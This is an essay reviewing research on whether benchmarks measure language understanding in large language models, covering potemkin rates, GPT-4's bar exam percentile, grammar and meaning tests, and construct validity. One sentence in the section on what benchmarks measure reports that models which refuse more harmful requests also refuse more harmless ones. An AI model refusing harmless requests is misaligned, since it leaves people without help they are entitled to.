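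The average rate was 0.62, again after doubling, so the models gave an unexpected mark in 31 per cent of cases. The researchers call this a lower bound because the procedure misses every wrong answer that the model marks as right. But it is a lower bound on how often something went wrong at any step, and each step adds a chance of error. A model that made independent mistakes in 19 per cent of its answers and 19 per cent of its marks would disagree with itself about 31 per cent of the time. The marking instructions also required the model to accept an answer only if it was completely correct, including the reasoning, so a right answer with a clumsy explanation could count as a potemkin.

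### Whether people would have done better

The argument depends on a difference between models and people, but the researchers did not give people the same tasks. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, and their appendix includes examples selected to illustrate this. The LessWrong post objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people. This counts against the experiment, which used definitions as keystones, but not against the framework, which defines a keystone as whatever set of questions shows that a person understands a concept.

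Some of the tasks would be hard for many people who know the definition. In a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, players choose their actions at random, with probabilities that neither player can gain by changing. One generation task asked for a game in which a player takes the first of two actions with a specified probability, such as 0.3. The solver has to realise that this probability depends on the opponent's payoffs, which must make both of the opponent's options equally good. For example, the opponent's first option could pay 8 or 2, depending on the player's action, and the second 1 or 5:

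0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8

A student could know exactly what an equilibrium is and still get this wrong. That may partly explain why 71 per cent of the generated games failed, including every one by Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL. The conditions sometimes also required all the numbers in a game to be different, and a model can break such a rule without misunderstanding the concept.

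The researchers considered the objection that one definition is too little to ask for. In a simulation, they also required a model to classify up to four examples correctly, and then counted it as understanding the concept if it answered ten further questions. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four examples. They call this gain modest, but if all ten answers have to be right, a model with a 91 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would pass only about 40 per cent of the time. The simulation suggests that a definition plus a few questions about use makes a much better exam than a definition alone, even for a model.

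### The labels

In game theory, the researchers used programs to check the generated and edited games, so these labels are probably reliable. For literary techniques, they graded the models' writing themselves. They also graded all the definitions.

The labels for psychological biases are the most doubtful. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a particular bias. In one post, a young man worries because his girlfriend is secretive and never lets him see her phone. The psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the assumption that other people are more selfish than oneself. Experts could reasonably disagree about this, and the paper does not report how often they did. When the vote was two to one, a model that sided with the minority was marked wrong.

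Because the potemkin rate doubles the error rate, it also doubles the effect of wrong labels. If one label in ten were wrong, a model that classified every post correctly would appear to make 10 per cent errors and get a potemkin rate of 0.20. Poor labels could explain why models did worst at classifying these posts, even though psychologists usually accepted the examples they wrote of the same biases. Poor labels cannot explain the haiku that began "Old man", or the errors in checked games.

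### Mistakes and misunderstandings

The framework does not distinguish slips from misunderstandings. Because f gives each string one fixed answer, a single wrong answer means that the interpretation is not f∗. By this standard, a poet who once miscounted a syllable would not understand haikus. A model that accepts an example in one query and rejects it in the next does not have a single f. A potemkin rate therefore counts both misunderstandings and lapses that the model might avoid on a second attempt.

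Research on a related gap suggests that help in the prompt can prevent many such failures. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested whether small open models could recognise what someone in a story knows or believes and then predict what that person will do. A question might describe a shopper who picks up a sealed carton of sour milk. She can't know the milk is sour, so she will probably pay for it.

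Llama-3.1-8B recognised people's mental states 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time, considerably worse than guessing between the two options. A reminder about the mental state raised its accuracy to 63.2 per cent, so the model could do much better than its first score suggested. Saxena and colleagues add that such an improvement does not prove the model had the necessary knowledge all along, since the reminder may have supplied part of it.

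### From definitions to exams

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that high potemkin rates invalidate existing benchmarks as measures of understanding. Their main experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could use a concept. It did not test whether models with high exam scores used concepts better than models with low ones, and many exams require using concepts as well as defining them. The automated procedure is more relevant because it starts from benchmark questions, but its results mix errors in answering with errors in marking.

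The general warning does not depend on these rates. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) points out that designers calibrate psychological and educational tests to a particular human population, and argues that a model's score is weak evidence of human-like traits until someone has checked what the test measures in models. Evaluators need not abandon human exams altogether. They could check whether models that pass an exam also do well at the work it is supposed to predict, as they would for people.

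Newer models have replaced all those that Mancoridis and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so the potemkin rates in that study do not describe current models. Higher accuracy alone would not show that current models misunderstand things as people do, because a more accurate model could still make mistakes unlike those people make.

*CogGym* (2026), which compares models' answers with those of participants in published psychology experiments, gives some evidence that newer models still differ from people. When researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with new participants, the squared correlation between the new and original average answers was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 0.62, so the model matched the original participants less closely than the new participants did. This does not show that the model understood less, because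 a model that avoided a common human error would also match people less well.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

A model's percentile on an exam also depends heavily on which people it is compared with. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI announced that GPT-4, now long out of date, had passed a simulated version of the bar exam for American lawyers with a score around the top 10 per cent of test takers. News organisations repeated the figure widely.

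*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) reports that OpenAI had not documented how it calculated GPT-4's percentile, and that the exam's organisers do not publish percentiles. GPT-4's reported score was 298 out of 400. An unofficial chart based on the February 2019 Illinois exam put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than the July candidates. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups.

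| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume normally distributed scores. The overall figure for people who passed is easy to check. Out of 100 first-time candidates, about 62 score below GPT-4, and 31 of those score below 270, the most common pass mark. So 69 pass, and 31 of them (62 minus 31) score below GPT-4. That is 45 per cent, though Martínez's abstract gives 48. When an earlier version of his paper appeared, VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected his conclusion.

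Martínez replicated the multiple-choice result, with GPT-4 answering 75.6 per cent of the questions correctly, against 75.7 per cent in the original test. He had more doubts about the essays, which make up half of the score. The original graders were lawyers, but they reported neither training in grading bar exams nor using the official kind of scoring guide. They compared GPT-4's essays with good answers published by the state of Maryland, without knowing what marks those answers had received.

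GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. It got 70.9 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right when told only to answer the question, and 79.5 per cent when given worked examples and more guidance. Among July candidates, that difference would move it from the 70th percentile to the 95th.

Even an undisputed percentile would not have shown how well GPT-4 could practise law. Martínez notes that the exam covers general law rather than the law of any particular state, and that its multiple-choice questions are unlike a lawyer's daily tasks. The exam has the same limits for human candidates, but most of them have also been through law school, where they had to do many things the exam does not test. They also sit the exam without books, whereas GPT-4 was trained on a huge amount of text and in effect took an open-book exam.

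## Separating grammar, meaning and use in current models

A bar exam essay requires correct grammar, knowledge of the law and reasoning, and its mark combines all of them. A model that writes flawless English but gets the law wrong can receive the same mark as one that gets the law right but writes poor English. To find out which abilities a model has, testers need to divide language ability into parts and test each separately.

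*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of linguistic competence, formal and functional. Formal competence is knowing the rules and regularities of a language. An English speaker with formal competence knows that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not. She says "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", making the verb agree with "dogs" even though "bedroom" is closer, and she knows exceptions such as "a beautiful five days in New York", where "a" goes with a plural. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also draws on reasoning, knowledge, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people think.

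GPT-2, a model from 2019, was much better at grammar than at meaning. When it was given the phrase "The meaning of life is", its continuation included the sentence "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics". The sentence is grammatical, but it is hard to say what it means.

Mahowald and colleagues divide meaning between formal and functional competence. They count word meanings, and how those meanings combine in a sentence, as formal competence. They count general knowledge of concepts, which people also use to make sense of a picture, as functional competence. A reader of "The doctor was paid by the actor" needs formal competence to work out who got the money and functional competence to guess what it was for.

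### Evidence from the brain, and whether it applies to models

Mahowald and colleagues base the division on studies of people. In brain scans, a network of areas, typically on the left side, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. People with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, usually after a stroke, may still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect.

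The evidence from aphasia has limited relevance to language models because it shows that thinking can survive without language, whereas the worry about models is that they may have fluent language without thinking. The brain scans are more relevant, but everyone scanned could both think and use language. Neuroscientists also disagree about the evidence. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) cites one group of critics who think it relies too much on scans, and another who doubt that formal and functional use can be separated at all.

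Even if the human brain is organised this way, a model need not be. Hanna and colleagues looked for this division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used five formal tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, and five functional ones, such as naming a country's capital. For each task they searched for a circuit, a small set of connections that keeps at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when the rest of the network is disabled.

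If grammar had its own machinery, the circuits for different formal tasks would share many connections, and few with the circuits for functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues found little sign of this. On a scale from 0 (no shared connections) to 1 (identical circuits), the median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. They found more support for the division when they tested each task's circuit on other tasks. The median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when the circuit and the task were of different kinds. The models were small and had not been trained as assistants, so larger ones may be organised differently.

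Van Dijk and colleagues consider the distinction useful whether or not one accepts its basis in the brain. I agree, because a tester only needs to know whether a model can have one ability without the other. Training records suggest that it can. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 scored above 80 per cent on a grammar test within its first 25 billion tokens of training text, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on questions about people with false beliefs.

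*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses a model's internal states to predict activity in people's brains. A difference between the predictions for the left and right sides emerged between 5 and 13 billion tokens of training, when the model began to write well-formed prose. The model's scores in mathematics and commonsense reasoning did not follow the same pattern.

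The timing does not prove that there are two kinds of competence, because the questions about false beliefs may just be harder. Children learn addition before long division, although both are arithmetic.

*Language Models Model Language* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It rejects critics' demands that language models show "deep structure" or grounded meaning, because only certain linguistic theories require them. It treats language as the totality of texts and argues that models are imperfect because language is all they model. This dispute is about what counts as language, so a user who wants a correct answer still has to find out whether the model can supply more than well-formed text.

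Mahowald and colleagues judged that models up to GPT-4 had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. Their judgement of functional competence is out of date. Hanna and colleagues wrote in 2025 that further training had already markedly improved models' reasoning.

### Comparing the probabilities of two sentences

Researchers often test formal competence with minimal pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable, and check which one the model assigns a higher probability. The model doesn't have to answer a question or follow an instruction, so the method also works on small models that can do neither.

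An example from Mahowald and colleagues can be made into such a pair:

The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table.

The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet is on the table.

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities the model gives each word in turn. The two sentences are identical up to "cabinet", so the first eight words contribute the same factor to both products and cannot affect which is larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model then gives "are" a probability of 0.20 and "is" 0.05, and gives "on the table" 0.02 after "are" and 0.03 after "is".

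0.20 × 0.02 = 0.0040

0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015

The model gets this pair right because it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. A simple program that counted only neighbouring words would probably get it wrong, because "cabinet is" is more common than "cabinet are". To get such pairs right reliably, a model has to connect the verb with "keys", seven words earlier. When the two sentences differ in length, researchers usually divide each sentence's log probability by its number of tokens, so that the longer one isn't penalised for its length.

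The best-known collection, BLiMP, has sentence pairs for 67 grammatical phenomena. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Mahowald and colleagues report that a model trained on about as much language as a child might hear scored 86 per cent in 2023, while people scored 89 per cent.

An average over 67 phenomena can hide weak spots. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) lists scores between 74.1 and 98.4 per cent for just one phenomenon, irregular participles used as adjectives ("the broken vase" versus "the broke vase").

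BLiMP also doesn't test whether a sentence suits its context. "I saw a dog. A dog barked at me" is grammatical, but if there was only one dog, an English speaker would say "the dog" the second time. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could predict words such as "a" and "the" correctly, combine them freely with different nouns, and use them appropriately in context. Success on one test did not guarantee success on the others. Models trained on about as much language as a child receives lacked knowledge that English-learning children show by the age of two or three. Only some models with much more training had it.

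### What grammatical constructions mean

Some patterns of words have a meaning of their own. "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that Emma is harder to help, whoever the two women are. Mahowald and colleagues describe models that recognised the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble drawing conclusions from it.

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) turns nine such constructions into minimal pairs. Each item begins with a sentence such as the one about Lisa and Emma. One version continues "Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa", and the other swaps the names. Both continuations are grammatical and contain the same words, so a model can't choose between them by grammar or word frequency and has to use the first sentence.

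Oba and Sugawara checked 896 of the items by giving each one to three native English speakers. The table shows how often at least two of the three chose the intended continuation, alongside the pattern in the models' results.

| Construction | Example | People (%) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let alone | He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma | 97.3 | Clear gains only in larger models |
| Comparative correlative | The harder you work, the stronger you become | 100 | Clear gains only in larger models |
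| Ditransitive | Anna bought Ben a gift | 100 | Gains from about 1.4 billion parameters |
| Conative | She kicked at the ball | 67.9 | No clear gain with size |
| All nine | | 96.7 | 53.7 to 67.4 per cent for four small, older models |

The human figure of 96.7 per cent comes from a majority vote of three people, which cancels many individual mistakes. All three gave the same answer on 83.6 per cent of the items. Together, these figures put individual accuracy between 91 and 93 per cent, which is a fairer comparison for a single model.

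The conative items are a doubtful test. The intended answer is that "She kicked at the ball" leaves it unclear whether she kicked it, but in about a third of these items most people chose the other continuation. A model that does badly on them may be no worse than an ordinary reader.

Oba and Sugawara's conclusion that understanding of constructions "remains limited even in large language models" is too general, because GPT-5, since superseded, interpreted most of the constructions in their test accurately. The limits they describe are mainly those of openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters. But GPT-5's success doesn't establish a general grasp of constructions, because the test covers nine patterns, in short English sentences without a wider context. GPT-5 also had an advantage, because it wrote the sentences, and the researchers kept only the items that a model had judged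 consistent. GPT-5's probabilities were not available, so the researchers asked it to choose the likelier version, a different task from the one they gave the open models.

The open models' mistakes show how a correct answer can mislead. From "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", a model may correctly infer that Gianna provided the receipt. But if it still picks Gianna when the names are swapped, it was not using the construction. Oba and Sugawara tracked this kind of bias in OLMo 2 during training. The model guessed at first, then acquired the bias, and later lost much of it as its answers improved.

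Oba and Sugawara also replaced the content words with invented ones, leaving only the grammatical pattern to go by. The scores of Llama-3.1, the largest open model in the study, dropped sharply but stayed slightly above chance. They contrast this with people, who can get some meaning from a sentence like "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax". But the human evidence comes from an earlier experiment with different questions, so nobody knows how far people's scores would drop on these items.

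### Grammatical errors in thirty languages

Minimal pairs show which of two sentences a model prefers, but an editor usually has only one sentence and must decide whether it contains a mistake. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested whether models can do this in 30 languages, from English and Chinese to Fijian and Dzongkha. They gave each model 100 sentences per language, half of them with an error, and asked whether there were any grammar or spelling issues.

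One sample sentence, the Finnish for "We were supposed to go to Thailand", has the wrong ending on "Thailand" (*Thaimaaseen* instead of *Thaimaahan*). Other sentences are correct but look wrong. tcworld's *How well do AI models really master different languages?* gives an English example: "Everything I told you is what I thought I had said I would."

The main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for chance. When half the sentences contain errors, it is close to the share of errors caught plus the share of correct sentences passed, minus 1. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught 78 per cent of the errors and passed 58 per cent of the correct sentences:

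0.78 + 0.58 − 1 = 0.36

Claude Fable 5 was the only other model to score above 0.3. The median score of the 53 models was −0.02, and 29 of them scored at or below chance even at their best settings. Many of these models translate well and write fluently in the same languages. Burkert and colleagues conclude that models' fluency differs sharply from their proficiency.

The low scores depend heavily on how the researchers chose the sentences. Professional linguists wrote candidates while a program showed them which of five models got each one wrong. A sentence qualified only if at least two models got it wrong, and the researchers then kept the hardest. Models that make similar errors will do badly on such a collection, and some score below chance. On sentences that linguists had checked but nobody had selected for difficulty, the same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94, with Gemini 3.1 Pro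 at the top. The test therefore shows that models have blind spots in grammar, but it doesn't measure how often users will run into them.

It is also uncertain how many of the errors a native speaker would notice. Burkert and colleagues say that educated native speakers would catch them, but they did not give the test to any. Two linguists checked each sentence, but they could see its label and an explanation of the error. That is a good way to establish that the error is real, but it doesn't measure whether a reader would spot it unaided. Native speakers often make many of these errors themselves, which the researchers suggest is why models accept them. In such cases the model has learned how people write rather than what grammar books recommend.

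Asking a model a yes/no question measures something different from comparing probabilities, and researchers disagree about which better shows what the model knows about grammar.

M-GATE also gives a reason not to speak of a model's "general" command of languages. Grammar and translation scores correlated at only 0.56 across models. OpenAI's GPT-5 models were among the best translators but weak at finding errors, while the Mistral models were among the weakest translators but in the upper half for grammar. Letting a model reason before answering improved translation in all 27 comparisons but made some models considerably worse at judging sentences. Some of this divergence may come from selecting sentences that had fooled particular models.

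### Implied meaning

Speakers often mean more than their words state. In an example from Burkert and colleagues, a speaker says "I'm not saying he lied", but adds that the man's figures differ from those in the source documents. The remark accuses the man of lying but lets the speaker deny having done so. A listener needs functional competence to recognize the accusation, because nothing in the grammar marks it as one.

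The translation half of M-GATE contains many such sentences. A model translates an English sentence into another language and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three language models compare the result with the original and score from 0 to 1 how much of the meaning survived, including irony, hedging and indirect speech. Across the models tested, the average score was 0.63 for this kind of sentence, 0.62 for sentences with unstated content such as cultural allusions, and 0.79 for simple control sentences.

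The judges were reasonably reliable. On 300 examples, their average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional linguists. The averages include languages in which models do poorly at everything, such as Fijian, but this applies to the control sentences too, so it can't explain the difference.

Round-trip translation is still an indirect test of whether a model grasps an implication. A model could translate "I'm not saying he lied, but" phrase by phrase and keep the accusation without recognising it, or it could recognise the accusation but fail to express it in Kinyarwanda. Asking the model what the speaker meant, as Bonard did with the forgotten wallet, would be more direct.

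Keeping track of who did what was one of the most consistent difficulties. A sentence saying that she dismissed his concerns may come back from the round trip saying only that someone dismissed the concerns. The strongest models scored at least 0.83 on the hardest sentences, where the average across 53 models was below 0.5, so the average is a poor guide to the best model's performance.

### Prompts in non-native English

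The quality of a model's answer may also depend on the language of the question. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied this in *Lost in Translation*, using the FABLE dataset. They took real requests that Chinese speakers had made to chatbots, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate them into English at several levels of proficiency. They varied content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation) separately, each on a four-point scale. They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 models with openly available parameters.

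The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but they tended to match the prompt's organisation, vocabulary and depth of content, so a user with a limited vocabulary got a plainer answer. Answers to less fluent prompts were also worse overall. Each one-point improvement in one aspect of the prompt went with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality, on a five-point scale. Moving from the lowest level to the highest takes three steps, which corresponds to a gain of 0.12 to 0.42 points. A model ten times as large gained about 0.21 points.

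These results do not mean that models misunderstand non-native English in general. Content and mechanics had the largest effects, and content here means relevance and the development of ideas, which most people would not count as fluency. A vague request also gives a human helper less to work with, and Zhou and colleagues did not include human helpers for comparison. When they compared prompts with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with worse answers.

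The prompts were also a model's imitations of learners' English. People who checked 100 of them rated how well they preserved the original meaning at an average of 4.13 out of 5, so a few answers may have been worse because the imitation had changed the request. Another model scored the answers, and its scores correlated at 0.55 with those of two people. The effect is probably real, but its size for actual learners is uncertain.

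### Analysing the structure of a sentence

In *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023, revised 2025) tested whether language models can diagram a sentence's grammar, a skill that linguists have but most fluent English speakers lack. They wrote 30 new sentences for each task, and three linguistics graduate students marked the answers.

One sentence was "Eliza wanted her cast out." It can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or that she wanted some woman expelled. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, drew a correct diagram for each reading. GPT-4, an older model, labelled the sentence ambiguous but produced confused diagrams. The diagrams are much better evidence than the labels, because every sentence in this task was ambiguous and a model could get full marks for labelling by always answering yes.

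| Task | o1 | Best of three older models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagrams of both readings of an ambiguous sentence | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Diagram of a phrase nested inside a similar phrase | 0.87 | about 0.36 |
| Diagram showing where a moved word came from | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Conditions for a sound rule in an invented language | 0.63 | below 0.14 |

In the third task, a model had to show that "when" in "When do you think she will arrive?" belongs with "arrive". In the last, it had to work out a rule from 40 invented words, for example that sounds such as *f* and *s* double between vowels. Because the words were invented, o1 could not have remembered the answers, although it must have learned the notation from linguistics texts.

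GPT-4 could correctly use a question like "When do you think she will arrive?" but usually failed to diagram such sentences. These failures are poor evidence against its formal competence, just as a native speaker's would be. o1's success shows skill in linguistics, which someone could have without speaking the language under analysis. Beguš and colleagues did not test people, so the scores cannot be compared with a typical linguistics student's, and newer models have since replaced o1.

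### The results side by side

The models in this table are the best for which the studies report results, and most now have successors.

| Ability | Test | Best score | Human score | What the result does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring the grammatical sentence | BLiMP | 86% for a model with child-sized training | 89% | Whether a sentence suits its context |
| Interpreting constructions | CxMP | GPT-5 accurate on most of the nine | 96.7% by majority vote | Other constructions, other languages, longer texts |
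| Spotting difficult grammatical errors | M-GATE, grammar | 0.36 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | None | Ordinary errors, on which models score 0.68 to 0.94 |
| Preserving meaning, including implied meaning | M-GATE, translation | 0.82 on the harder sentences (GPT-5.5) | None | Whether the model recognised what the speaker implied |
| Coping with non-native English | FABLE | Loss of 0.04 to 0.14 points per step, average of 34 models | None | Real learners' prompts, models without open parameters |
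| Diagramming sentences | Beguš and colleagues | 0.63 to 0.93 (o1) | None | Using the same sentences in conversation |

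## From a claim about understanding to a test that can support it

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse on the difficult sentences in Burkert and colleagues' grammar test than on ordinary ones. Which result matters depends on the claim. The result on difficult sentences is more relevant to whether the model can find the last few mistakes in a dictionary, and the result on ordinary ones to whether it can help with emails. The claim that the model "knows grammar" is too vague for us to know which result to use.

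Psychologists have long worked on this problem, because they cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly either. They call such an attribute a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out what evidence a claim of construct validity needs.

In their main example, which is invented, students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) If the tester only wants to predict sweating, he has nothing more to explain. But if he says the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone can object that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. He then needs other evidence. The scores also correlate at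 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense the person is, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims. Of the two traits, only anxiety explains this whole pattern.

Cronbach and Meehl add that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". The same score may be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another, so calling a benchmark valid makes little sense without naming the claim it is meant to support.

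### Coverage, agreement and difference

A test has content validity if its items are a fair sample of everything the tester wants to know about. The tester has to define that range first and then sample from it systematically. A spelling test made up only of words ending in "-tion" would lack content validity, however well it predicted the spelling of other such words.

Other checks compare scores on different tests. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree, preferably when they measure it in different ways. Discriminant validity means that the score does not just track something else. Cronbach and Meehl describe the reasoning, but the usual names for these checks come from Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959).

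The George Washington Social Intelligence Test had poor discriminant validity. Its parts on remembering faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of a general test of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. There was therefore little reason to think that the test measured a separate social ability.

The form of a test also affects scores. In one study that Campbell and Fiske discuss, children's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the same classmates' honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Perhaps the children gave classmates they liked high ratings on everything. To separate an ability from the method of testing it, Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two abilities, each by at least two methods.

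### Winograd schemas and ordinary pronouns

Researchers designed Winograd schemas to be harder than the pronouns in ordinary text. If they succeeded, a system that beats another on Winograd schemas should also beat it on ordinary pronouns. Porada calls this the challenge set assumption, and he tested it on 11 collections of pronoun problems. Six came from existing texts, such as news, web forums and English exams, and five resembled Winograd schemas. He gave every problem the same form, with a passage, a pronoun and two possible referents, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

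He compared Llama 3.1, a general language model given 32 worked examples, with Maverick, a system trained specifically to find expressions that refer to the same thing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the collections.

| Problems | Llama 3.1 (70B) | Maverick | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 82 | 71 | 84 |
| OntoGUM (varied ordinary text) | 84 | 90 | 90 |
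| PreCo (English exams) | 88 | 94 | 95 |

Llama 3.1 did better than Maverick on Winograd schemas but worse on ordinary text, so the assumption failed. Both programs date from 2024, so this was not an old program beating a new one. Language models generally beat an older system of hand-written rules on both kinds of problem.

Part of Maverick's lead may come from its training data, which followed the same conventions as OntoGUM about what counts as referring to the same thing. But it also led on collections with other conventions. Porada considered whether Llama was making too little use of gender and number, which often show what an ordinary pronoun refers to but by design never do in a Winograd schema. On one collection, stating the candidates' gender in the prompt raised Llama's accuracy only from 86 to 87 per cent, and stating their number lowered it to 85. The cause of Maverick's lead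 is still unclear.

The combined system used Maverick's answer when Maverick had linked the pronoun to several other expressions in the text, and Llama's answer otherwise. It did better than either system alone on two of the three collections, so the two systems made partly different mistakes. Interpreting pronouns well seems to involve several skills, and each kind of test gives more weight to some of them. Newer models may do well on both kinds of test, but we could not tell that from a Winograd score alone.

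### Whether scores separate one ability from another

Calling a benchmark a test of reasoning implies that it measures something other than knowledge. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks on which the models barely differed or had trouble with the answer format. They then grouped the remaining 48 by what each was supposed to measure and compared the resulting model rankings. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. The overall findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

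Desai and colleagues distinguished three scoring formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a key exactly, and free answers marked by a language model. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. Campbell and Fiske found the same effect in the children's ratings.

BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. When models were ranked by BBQ accuracy, the order was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other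 bias benchmarks, so a better score may just mean better reasoning.

We can't conclude from Desai and colleagues' rankings that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability in models. Among schoolchildren of different ages, those with bigger feet tend to know more words because they are older. Similarly, larger models tend to be better at most things, and Desai and colleagues did not remove this common influence before comparing the rankings. Their method can detect a difference when it is large enough. For example, models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a benchmark that rewards refusing harmful requests and one that rewards answering harmless ones ranked the models in nearly opposite orders.

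Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to take model size into account. The data were the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. The usual way to look for abilities behind such scores is factor analysis, which assumes that

x = Lf + e

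Here x is the list of a model's scores, f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, and L gives the weight of each ability in each task. The error term e covers anything specific to a single task, such as confusing instructions. A computer then searches for the abilities and weights that best reproduce how scores on different tasks rise and fall together.

This standard analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared. Other researchers had found such a factor and interpreted it as a general ability. Kearns suspected that it stood in for the number of parameters, and revised the analysis to let size influence the abilities directly. Kearns also replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, since scores flatten out near chance and near 100 per cent. In the new analysis, the three largest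 factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent, and Kearns concluded that the general factor had been an illusion created by size.

The thesis's own results cast doubt on this explanation. With the S-shaped curve but without model size, the figures were almost the same, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size also explained less than half of the variation in that factor, so something else that strong models have in common may contribute to it.

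Kearns also states that the new analysis predicts scores on unseen tasks better than an existing method. It made smaller errors on 12 of the 19 tasks when each was left out in turn, but a fair coin tossed 19 times would land heads at least that often about 18 per cent of the time. One task, working out when in the day someone could have done something, accounted for about 70 per cent of the difference in average error. Kearns's significance test gave a p-value of 0.637, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

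The method is still a good way to find out whether tests with the same name belong together. But neither study has produced an agreed list of separate abilities in models, so the designer of a new test can't validate it just by checking it against such a list.

### How benchmark designers choose and check items

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024 and found that some practices were much rarer than one might expect.

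| Practice | Share of benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Defining what the benchmark measures | 78.2 |
| Giving evidence that it measures this | 53.4 |
| Comparing it with similar benchmarks | 35.2 |
| Including a human baseline | 32.4 |
| Reporting uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0 |

Almost half of the definitions concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness. A second reviewer read 46 of the papers, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately, so small differences between these percentages mean little. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

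Content validity was often weak. In 12.3 per cent of the benchmarks, all the items came from readily available data, and in another 27.0 per cent some of them did. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam written for students working without calculators. It uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles awkward numbers.

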